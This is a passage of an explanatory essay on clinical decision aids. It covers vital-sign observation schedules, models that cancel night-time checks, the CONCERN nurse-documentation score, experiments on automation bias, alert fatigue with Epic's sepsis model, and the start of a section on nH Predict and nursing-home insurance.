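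We can't tell from 17 volunteers at one hospital how often any of this happened, and the researchers recruited them through a survey about night-time compliance, which may have attracted people with grievances. Still, the nurses had little to gain by describing how they broke the rules, and ten of the 17 saw benefits in the target. One remembered finding a patient whose vital signs nobody had taken for more than 18 hours, because each shift had relied on the previous one to say which patients still needed checks. Several said that a routine night check had shown that a patient they thought was stable was getting worse.

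The score, the device and the intervals stayed the same when the hospital started comparing wards on their punctuality. But a ward nurse's opinion, which could previously change when a patient was checked at night, often no longer could. By the test used here, the hospital had turned a decision aid into a replacement for clinical judgement. It could have partly reversed this by adding a box for nurses to give their reasons for late checks, as Hope and colleagues recommend. The college had asked for reasons in the clinical notes, but a manager looking at a table of late checks doesn't see those notes.

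### How closely wards follow the clock

Nurses in two Welsh hospitals also often departed from the schedule. In *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards*, Noë, Bullock and colleagues (2022) analysed 244,131 sets of observations from eight wards in 2019. On each ward, between 50% and 75% of checks came within the interval the software displayed. Across all wards, about another quarter were late by no more than a third of the interval, and the rest were later. The researchers also counted more than 20,000 missed checks, even though they counted at most two in a row.

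Overall, the Welsh wards did 83% of their recorded checks within 133% of the interval, so they would have met the English hospital's 80% target. Counting missed checks as failures lowers the figure to 76%, below the target. A compliance rate used to rank wards can therefore depend heavily on how missed checks are counted.

The timing suggests that staff were managing the schedule more than neglecting it. They did the checks in two to four rounds a day, doing some early and delaying others. They did only 4% of checks between midnight and five in the morning, a period that makes up 21% of the day. The researchers found no significant bunching for patients with a score of 3 or more, so nurses seem to have kept closer to the individual timetable when the patient was sicker. In *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks*, Ironside-Smith, Noë and colleagues (2024) traced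 the order in which staff moved from bed to bed in 770,720 recordings from 20 Welsh wards. They found much the same habits across the wards, with staff doing chains of checks along the ward and single extra checks in between.

Ironside-Smith and colleagues also cite studies in which patients with high scores and short intervals had the most missed checks. The sickest patients can get the most attention and still have the worst compliance figures, because a nurse who is 40 minutes late for an hourly check misses the English target by a wide margin, while the same delay hardly matters on a 12-hour interval. Staffing explains some of the lateness, but Hope and colleagues report from earlier research that it doesn't explain most of it.

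It is hard to tell whether departing from the schedule harms patients. *Efficacy of Early Warning Scores as the Prediction Tool for Detecting Patients* cites a finding that staff failed to adjust the frequency of checks in about half of cases, and that these failures were associated with higher mortality within 30 days. The link may not be causal, because an overstretched ward might miss checks and also lose more patients for other reasons. The benefit of the schedule itself is also uncertain. According to *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds*, a paper on continuous monitoring, nobody has documented an effect of the National Early Warning Score on illness or death. One possible reason is that patients get worse between checks. However, Hope and colleagues cite a study in which hospital deaths fell after an electronic version of such a score was introduced.

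Nurses using their own judgment may check patients more often than a score would require. Endo, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Next Vital Sign Observation Interval as a Learning Objective*, asked 27 nurses at a Japanese university hospital to examine a patient simulator and choose the time of the next check. In one scenario, the simulated patient had a breathing rate of 24 and a pulse of 120. If everything else was normal, the NEWS2 score would be 4, which corresponds to an interval of four to six hours. The nurses' median choice was one hour, and the more experienced nurses tended to choose shorter intervals. In a milder scenario, which would score 1 on the same assumption, the median was three hours.

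The sample was tiny, most of the nurses had only a few years' experience, and they had no other patients waiting. But the college's table gives minimum visit frequencies, and the nurses wanted to see this patient much more often than that. A ward that measures only whether nurses meet the minimum can't tell when they sensibly exceed it.

### Models that cancel the night check

Waking patients does some harm. Poor sleep in hospital is associated with delirium, high blood pressure and weaker immunity, according to the research that Tóth and colleagues review, and patients often complain about it. Many American hospitals check patients at night under a standing order, whatever their condition. *Promoting a Sleep-friendly Environment by Minimizing Overnight Room Entries* describes a children's service that tried to reduce these checks but could not remove the four-hourly default from its admission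 orders. Physicians were reluctant to choose longer intervals in case they missed the first signs of deterioration. The service used a checklist to cut night-time room entries by 16%, but it could not sustain a change in the vital-sign orders.

A prediction might give physicians the confidence to cancel routine overnight checks of vital signs. The University of California, San Francisco tested this in a randomised trial from March to November 2019, covering 1,930 hospital stays by 1,699 patients on its general medical service. A logistic regression used live data from the patient's record to estimate whether their vital signs would stay within the normal range overnight. If this was likely, the software notified the physician, who could cancel the night's checks, postpone the notification for an hour or dismiss it for the day. The checks went ahead unless the physician cancelled them.

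Patients in the intervention group averaged 0.97 night-time checks, about 30% fewer than the control group's 1.41. The trial's main aim was to prevent delirium, but it did not show a benefit. Delirium occurred in 11% of stays in the intervention group and 13% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forty-nine patients in the intervention group and 47 in the control group went to intensive care. There were two emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest with the model and nine without, a difference also compatible with chance.

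The safety result is reassuring but imprecise. With about 965 stays in each group, the trial could have missed a rise of up to two percentage points in transfers to intensive care, from a baseline of 5%. The trial also tested the model with physicians who could overrule it. Some of the safety may have come from physicians keeping the checks for patients they were unsure about, so the result may not apply to a hospital where the software cancels checks by itself.

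Tóth and colleagues developed a more ambitious model using about 2.3 million admissions to 14 hospitals at Northwell Health, a large system in New York. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence and so can pick up trends. The model uses a patient's age, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and a local early warning score to predict whether that score will reach 7 at any time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The researchers set the threshold so that staff could leave patients undisturbed on about half of all nights.

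At that threshold, the model wrongly classifies a patient as stable on 2 of every 10,000 patient-nights. The paper's abstract uses this figure, which makes the risk look as small as possible because the 10,000 include nights when nurses following the model would have woken the patient anyway. On the roughly 5,000 nights when they would have let the patient sleep, the same errors amount to one in 2,500. These errors are also 1.29%, or about one in 78, of the nights when the patient turned out to be unstable. A full 500-bed hospital would have one such error about every ten days.

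In the main test the model missed 132 unstable nights. On 77% of them the patient's score only just reached 7, and on two it reached 10. The researchers found no warning signs in the three days before each missed night. The vital signs had been flat and then abruptly got worse, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

Most of these patients had a fast pulse or were breathing quickly, and Tóth and colleagues argue that a nurse on her usual round would see that they weren't sleeping soundly. A heart monitor set to alert at 110 beats a minute would have detected 113 of the 132. These suggestions are reasonable, but they make the case for cancelling one visit depend on another visit or on a device. If a hospital cut night staff because the model had reduced the work, it would be removing the safeguard that the researchers relied on.

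The study is also limited because it defined instability by the score and did not examine deaths or transfers to intensive care. When it was published, Northwell had not yet used the model for patients. A plain logistic regression that used only the latest readings did nearly as well, though it would have spared 7% fewer nights. A hospital might prefer that version if it wanted its staff to understand why the model had cancelled a check.

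### Watching without visiting

Cameras and wearable sensors can keep taking measurements without a nurse having to visit. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes a camera being tested on a heart surgery ward at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, developed with the local technical university and Philips. AI analyses the video continuously to detect early signs that a patient is deteriorating. The camera is meant to fill the gaps between checks without replacing any of them.

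But once patients are monitored continuously, nurses have a reason to visit them less often. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes an American health system that gave wearable sensors to adult patients outside intensive care. Several units then lengthened the time between overnight checks from four hours to between six and eight. This saved about four hours of work per nursing shift, which care assistants spent helping patients move about and attending to their personal needs. If the time was spent that way, patients had fewer overnight blood pressure checks and more help with walking, which many would welcome.

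*Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep*, a 2026 review, concludes that wearables aren't ready to replace manual checks. Movement disturbs the readings, false alarms are common, and accuracy is doubtful in patients with an irregular heartbeat or poor circulation. Most devices also can't supply everything an early warning score needs. In NEWS2, for example, new confusion scores 3 points, which is enough on its own to trigger hourly checks, but someone has to talk to the patient to detect it.

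A nurse who comes to take a pulse also notices how the patient looks and behaves. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* attributes many avoidable deaths to delay in recognising changes in appearance or behaviour that had worried staff or relatives. It mentions Martha's Rule, which lets anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, start an urgent review. The United Kingdom introduced the rule after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff had not acted on her family's concerns. But relatives go home at night, when the nurse taking vital signs may be the only person who would see such a change.

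### A score made from nurses' attention

In the examples so far, data determined when nurses visited. An American system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) instead uses the visits as data. It was tested in the randomised trial of 74 hospital units that provided the best evidence for early warnings in the previous section.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model works. A worried nurse may take a blood pressure at an odd hour, add a comment to an oxygen reading, hold back a scheduled drug or write an extra note. The model uses the number and timing of these entries. For vital signs it ignores the measured values, so a pulse taken at an unusual time counts even if it is normal, and an abnormal pulse taken on schedule is treated like any other scheduled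 reading. The model also searches the text of nursing notes for 21 kinds of content, from chest pain to general concern. The key signal is documentation beyond what the hospital requires, because a nurse who records more than she has to has probably noticed something worrying.

CONCERN gives each patient a green, yellow or red mark. Rossetti and colleagues found that a red mark distinguished patients who would deteriorate 48 hours later from those who wouldn't about as well as a high National Early Warning Score did six hours ahead. The claim that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores comes from this comparison, which measures how informative the two scores are across many patients. It doesn't mean that each patient gets a warning 42 hours sooner.

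*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long test of CONCERN at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States. On half of the units, CONCERN's mark appeared in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It didn't interrupt them, and they could double-click it to see the reasons behind it. The hospitals kept their existing rules on deterioration, so nobody had to act on a red mark, and CONCERN was fully a decision aid.

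After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower on the units with the mark (confidence interval 22% to 47%). Sepsis was 7.5% less likely, and the average stay was 158 hours instead of 173. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which the researchers regard as a benefit because earlier transfer gives doctors more time to act. Cardiac arrest rates did not clearly differ.

The analysis counted only the first bad event in each stay, so a patient who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer and not as a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, some deaths could have gone uncounted rather than been prevented. If the units with the mark had matched the unadjusted rates of the other units, they would have had about 58 fewer transfers and 133 more deaths. Even if all 58 extra patients transferred had later died, more than half of the reduction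 in deaths would remain. The reduction is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than 36%.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* points out that nurses often find it hard to justify a worry when the vital signs are still normal and no score has reached its threshold. In Brisbane, some nurses kept quiet for that reason. Showing doctors and nurses what the nurses already suspect helps because a doctor can see a red mark without being persuaded first. Sarah Rossetti, the lead researcher, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions.

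### When the schedule sets the visits

CONCERN uses a nurse's visits as a sign of her worry, which works only as long as she has some say in when to make them.

Suppose a hospital requires six checks a day and a worried nurse adds three. The record shows nine checks, 50% more than required, some of them at unusual times. If the hospital then adopts a table like NEWS2, a patient who scores 5 must be checked 24 times a day. Three extra checks would raise that total by only 12.5%, and the nurse probably won't add any because she will be back within the hour anyway. Since checks now happen every hour, their timing no longer stands out either. If she adds none, the counts will be the same whether or not she is worried.

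If a developer retrained the model on the new data, its accuracy could still look good, because patients with frequent checks would still deteriorate more often than others. But their vital signs would have prompted those checks, so the model would be indirectly reproducing the early warning score. CONCERN was valuable because it could pick up a problem before the vital signs changed, and the retrained model would lose that ability.

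The damage would be partial, because comments, notes and withheld drugs would still reflect what the nurse thought. Rossetti and colleagues already treat a hospital's requirements as part of the model, and a developer could in principle subtract each patient's scheduled checks and count only the rest. This would require an accurate record of which checks were scheduled and which the nurse chose to make. In the English hospital with the red clocks, that record would have been poor, because some nurses took measurements they considered useless in order to protect the ward's figures, and others stopped the clock with a setting meant for something else. A model trained on those entries would have learned partly from how nurses responded to the target.

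CONCERN might also affect its own signal. If a red mark leads nurses to visit more, they document more, and the extra entries could keep the mark red. Fewer visits after a green mark would leave less for the model to detect. The developers trained it on records from 2015 to 2019, when no nurse could see a mark. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because staff saw the marks for a year and patients still did better. But the marks came with no rule about visits, so the trial's result wouldn't apply to a hospital that tied the observation interval to the colour.

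Each NEWS2 score determines when the nurse will next calculate one. If a patient begins to deteriorate at a random moment, the average wait until the next check is half the interval. That is 30 minutes for a patient who scored 5 and six hours for a patient who scored 0, whose chart still shows a reassuring score in the meantime.

When the Northwell researchers tested their model on the most recent four months of data, they hid the readings from every night on which it would have skipped the checks, so that it had to make later predictions without them. It performed as well as it had with all the readings, which is good evidence that it can work with fewer measurements. But the researchers could still use the hidden readings to find out when the model had been wrong, which a hospital that actually skipped the checks could not do.

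### Adding a visit and taking one away

When a score wrongly adds a visit, the nurse finds the patient well and records normal readings. The hospital can count these visits and raise the threshold if there are too many. But when a score wrongly removes a visit, there is no record of what the nurse would have found. If the patient recovers by morning, nobody discovers the error, and if the patient is found very ill at six o'clock, it may be impossible to tell when the trouble began. The nurse also misses the chance to form her own opinion of the patient and correct the prediction.

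This is a good reason for the college's rule that a nurse can add checks by herself but needs a senior colleague to reduce them. It also supports the design of the San Francisco trial, where the checks went ahead unless a physician cancelled them. If a physician was too busy to read the notification, the patient lost some sleep, which is much better than missing necessary checks.

The distinction is less clear on a ward with a fixed number of nurses. The 20 extra checks for a patient who moves from 4 points to 5 take up nursing time, possibly at the expense of a patient with a score of 0 whose nurse would otherwise have stopped to talk. This second patient loses the visit without even the check that the Northwell model would have provided before a cancellation. Adding visits by rule can therefore remove others by accident, and these leave no more trace than visits cancelled by software.

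A hospital that cancels checks can still find out how often it is wrong to do so if it keeps some of them. The San Francisco trial could compare outcomes because half of the stays went on as usual. After a trial ends, a hospital could keep checking a random tenth of the patients whose checks would be cancelled based on the model. With Northwell's error rate and 500 full beds, this would mean about 25 extra checks a night and roughly 100 nights before the first mistake turned up, so about 2,500 patients would lose sleep for each error found. To avoid waking so many patients, a hospital might reasonably choose a smaller sample or a heart monitor instead. Without any of these measures, it would know the model's error rate only from the period when nurses were still checking everyone.

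## When clinicians can and do disagree

Nurses rarely need anyone's agreement to add a check. Refusing a treatment that an alert has set in motion is harder, as Adam Hart found at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where he has been a nurse for 14 years. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Scientific American reports what happened next as he tells it:

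1. The hospital's software flagged the woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.
2. The hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids, quickly.
3. The charge nurse told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start the fluids.
4. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with so much fluid and that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused.
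5. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

In the Associated Press version, published by IBJ as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. Both versions rely on Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but described AI as one of many tools that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". Neither version establishes whether the woman had sepsis or whether the fluids would have harmed her.

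### Where Hart's judgement stopped counting

The flag alone didn't require anyone to act. The protocol attached a treatment to it before anyone had examined the patient, but staff can still set a protocol aside for a patient it doesn't suit. The hospital displaced Hart's judgement when he gave a specific reason for doing so and the charge nurse repeated the instruction. If he had obeyed, the woman would have received the same fluids whether he thought them helpful or dangerous.

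The physician's judgement did count, and it decided the treatment. But the physician joined in only because the argument was within earshot.

The hospital's statement may well describe how it regards its software, but Hart's dispute was with a protocol and a colleague. It could have ended the same way if another nurse had suspected sepsis and started the protocol by hand. A more accurate model would cause fewer of these disputes, but it would not change whose decision prevails when they occur.

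We don't have the charge nurse's account. They may have trusted the alert more than Hart's examination, or believed that only a physician could depart from the protocol. Untreated sepsis can kill, so they may also have insisted on the fluids after weighing the risks. The remedy depends on the reason, because teaching staff to question software would help with misplaced trust but not with the belief that they have no right to break a rule.

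### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

Misplaced trust of this kind is a form of automation bias, a concept the US Food and Drug Administration has also used in deciding which software to regulate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error it causes. A nurse who gives harmful fluids because of a false alert makes a commission error, and a doctor who never considers sepsis because no alert appeared makes an omission error. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

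Their own experiment measured commission errors among 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working model, so participants saw realistic mistakes. It did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

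The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right without help switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29 others, a participant who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer. The AI still reduced the mean error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

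The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice can be, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have happened anyway, because people can answer differently when they make a difficult estimate twice.

Participants could also go wrong without accepting the AI's answer. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information one has already seen, such as a number on a screen. Rosbach and colleagues measured it as

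reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|),

where "own" is the participant's earlier unaided estimate. The result is 0 if the participant ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its answer. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. Her reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. She has compromised, and may feel that she used her own judgement, but the compromise has carried her across the 25% line. The average reliance in the experiment was 0.51.

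More experienced participants relied on the AI less, while participants who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted answer therefore isn't good evidence that she has checked it.

### When the model declines to answer

One proposed remedy, called selective prediction, is to have the software withhold predictions that are likely to mislead. A hospital would normally do this by setting the model to give no prediction when its confidence is low. The clinician then decides alone, and developers have usually assumed that she decides as well as she would have without any AI.

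Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read about real patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes, which could occur in any combination: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of selected predictions, and had to confirm beforehand that this message was not an opinion about the patient.

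The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. A real hospital would not know which predictions were wrong, so it would hide them less accurately. The results below cover only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the prediction for hiding.

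| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The second row is a share of the decisions where the patient did not need the treatment, and the third row is a share of the decisions where the patient needed it. Hiding the bad predictions removed almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

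The researchers suggest that when the model gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, despite having confirmed that it meant no such thing. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing ones. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the share of treatments missed was only 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

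Everyone did the cases without AI first, which weakens the comparison with unaided work. Tiredness or haste could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both groups. The difference in overtreatment is more reliable because it is between two randomly assigned groups.

If the explanation about silence is right, it also matters for software that doesn't announce when it is abstaining. About half of the patients who deteriorate at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals never trigger an alert. A nurse who is reassured by the lack of an alert could make the same mistake about them, though a missing alert is less noticeable than a message on the screen and may have a weaker effect.

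### Who should give an opinion first?

A hospital can also ask clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their system was a chatbot that discussed diagnoses rather than a risk score, but the order matters for both.

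The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, 27 physicians saw the chatbot's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave their answers to the chatbot and could revise them. In both groups the chatbot could also list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Graders who didn't know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

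Physicians averaged 75% before they saw any AI output, 82% when the AI output came second and 85% when it came first. The chatbot alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher.

This result favours putting the AI first only if the AI is usually right, as it was here. Relying on a source that scores 87% will raise the average of someone who scores 75%. The trial had no group that received deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12.

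Letting the physician go first also leaves a record of what the physician thought, so the hospital can later tell whether the AI changed the decision and whether the change was an improvement. An average score doesn't capture this advantage.

But the chatbot was also influenced by the physicians. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the chatbot's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first and 48% when it went second, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answers. A second opinion that is influenced by the first is less likely to expose a mistake. Hospitals could avoid this by having the chatbot finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

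A risk score can also reflect clinicians' opinions. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and started treatment could raise the score that was meant to warn her.

### When staff stop reading alerts

Clinicians can also disregard correct alerts, particularly after many false ones, a problem usually called alert fatigue. The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of how a hospital can cause it.

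Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers often judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. Northwell Health researchers pooled the published tests and found an average of 0.65, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

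Part of the dispute over these figures concerns what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who evaluated the model says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A model can predict well which patients will be billed for sepsis and still be of little use to the nurse who receives its alerts.

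In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

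Most alerts from the better model are therefore still false. At the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, the model would flag about 188 of every 1,000 patients. About 25 of them would have sepsis and 163 would not, and the model would miss another 16 patients who had it. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right about the 163 but would ignore 25 people with a life-threatening condition. If the hospital instead gave every flagged patient the treatment that Hart refused to give, 163 people without sepsis would receive it.

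These figures understate the burden on staff because the model recalculates each score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to assess 24 to 69 scores, depending on the health system, for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend pausing repeat alerts, as Duke does with its deterioration model, and tested an eight-hour pause in a simulation.

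Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first. (Neither account of the Nevada case identifies the software involved.)

The simpler scores can also produce many alerts. At the larger of the two Brisbane hospitals that Blythe and colleagues studied, staff received about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, more than 400 a day.

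Vague or redundant alerts, as well as inaccurate ones, can lead staff to stop paying attention. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California tried the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, so she often followed them up and found nothing. The hospital had suggested that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, but Beebe says the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking, none of which it measures. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says this was because nurses were noticing the sickest patients sooner.

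An emergency physician in another study said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because "it has not proved helpful to what we do next". That complaint would apply even to an accurate score if it only confirmed what doctors already suspected.

Clinicians sometimes ignore an alert out of fatigue rather than disagreement. Hart examined his patient and found a reason to depart from the protocol, whereas a tired nurse who clicks an alert away has formed no opinion about the patient. Hospital records count both as overrides, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of judgement.

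### A second look at the patient

An alert can still be useful when the clinician decides against it. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 interview studies of clinicians who had used such systems in practice or in simulations. Disagreeing with an output prompted some clinicians to check their own decision by consulting a colleague, ordering a test, examining the patient again, rereading the record or monitoring the patient more closely. Parsons and colleagues use this finding to challenge the assumption in World Health Organization guidance that a system adds little value when clinicians disregard it.

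In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. Their system displays a patient's risk over time and the measurements behind it, so a clinician who disagrees can look for the reason. When clinicians disagreed with the system but its evidence was plausible, they often reflected further. Senior clinicians explored the data more than junior ones and took slightly longer over their cases.

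However, the clinicians were no more accurate with the system than without it. They felt significantly more confident, which is a little worrying because confidence went with heavier reliance in the pathology experiment. With 16 participants, Zhu and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The studies in Parsons's review rely on clinicians' own descriptions, so they can't show how often a second look found something important. Extra tests and examinations also take time, and some will be pointless. The interviews make it plausible that a dismissed alert sometimes helps, but they don't justify counting every one as a useful reminder.

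### What makes an override usable

A hospital can allow its staff to override an alert and still make it very hard to do so. To override one, a clinician needs time to examine the patient, information the model lacks, authority to change the patient's care, a quick way to record the reason, and confidence that they won't be penalised. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

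The most direct experimental evidence is about time pressure. In the pathology study, the countdown raised average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 19 times both with and without the countdown, but with it their wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. A countdown is artificial, and pathologists are more often short of time because they have too many cases. Clinicians in several of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed also said they had too little time to use the features that would let them question a prediction.

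For many sepsis alerts, clinicians should have time for a short examination before treatment. When Epic's second model was correct, its median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. Hart had less time because his patient already had dangerously low blood pressure, but he needed only a brief look to find the catheter.

The best reason to let clinicians disagree with a model is that they often have information it lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, gives the examples of how patients walk and answer questions. An intensive care physician in Parsons's review said a bedside visit would provide "one or two pieces of reliable, better-quality data" than the algorithm had. Doctors in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues that they gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the score.

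Clinicians don't always make good use of information that a model lacks. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians could read the patient's history, medications and examination findings, none of which the AI used, yet misleading predictions still lowered their accuracy from 62% to 50%. In Everett's trial, the chatbot received the whole written case, so physicians had no extra information. That trial therefore provides little evidence about situations such as a nurse seeing a catheter that isn't in the software's data.

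Clinicians in 13 of the 21 interview studies wanted to know which factors had most influenced a prediction. Listing these factors with an alert should make missing information easier to spot, but Zhu and colleagues cite research in which standard explanations of this kind often failed to help users detect errors.

The evidence on authority comes from cases and interviews. None of the three experiments tested it, because participants made the final decision themselves and the researchers couldn't observe what happens when a supervisor insists. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he needed a physician to change the treatment. One nurse in Parsons's review thought a prediction could also strengthen nurses' position, by helping them justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to discharge the patient. Whether an alert increases or reduces a nurse's influence probably depends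 on whether she agrees with it.

None of the experiments tested a quick way to record reasons. The best evidence that it matters comes from the English hospital whose database had no place to explain a late check, so nurses who had used their judgement appeared negligent. Recording a reason may also improve the decision. A senior physician in Parsons's review said that when a tool's recommendation differed from his plan, he looked further into the patient's history and set out his rationale. But if writing the reason takes too long, clinicians may follow the alert to save time. Data entry that didn't fit the clinical routine was an obstacle in two studies in the review.

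There is even less evidence on penalties for disagreeing. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations, according to IBJ, and one of its demands is protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice. This demand shows that nurses worry about punishment, but not how often hospitals punish them. Neither account of the Nevada case mentions any action against Hart, and the protection available to a nurse in his position depends on law and hospital policy. Some participants in the three experiments followed the AI when it was wrong, even though they could disagree without risking their jobs. Staff who expected to be disciplined for disagreeing would presumably follow it more often.

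## When a prediction sets how much care is paid for

Adam Hart could refuse to give the fluids because giving them was his job. A physical therapist in a nursing home cannot decide what her patient's insurer pays for. She can write in the notes that he needs three more weeks, but if the insurer stops paying on Friday, he goes home or pays for his stay himself.

A forecast can become a limit without any change to the model. Suppose software estimates that a woman with a broken hip will spend 17 days in a nursing home, because similar patients stayed about that long. Her insurer schedules a review for day 17 and asks its staff to explain any longer stay, so someone now has to justify day 18. Even if the software works well, many patients will need that justification, because a large share of them need to stay longer than the average.

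### nH Predict and the date of the review

About half of the Americans eligible for Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, get it through private insurers in a program called Medicare Advantage. The company naviHealth manages care after patients leave the hospital for several of these insurers, and its software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

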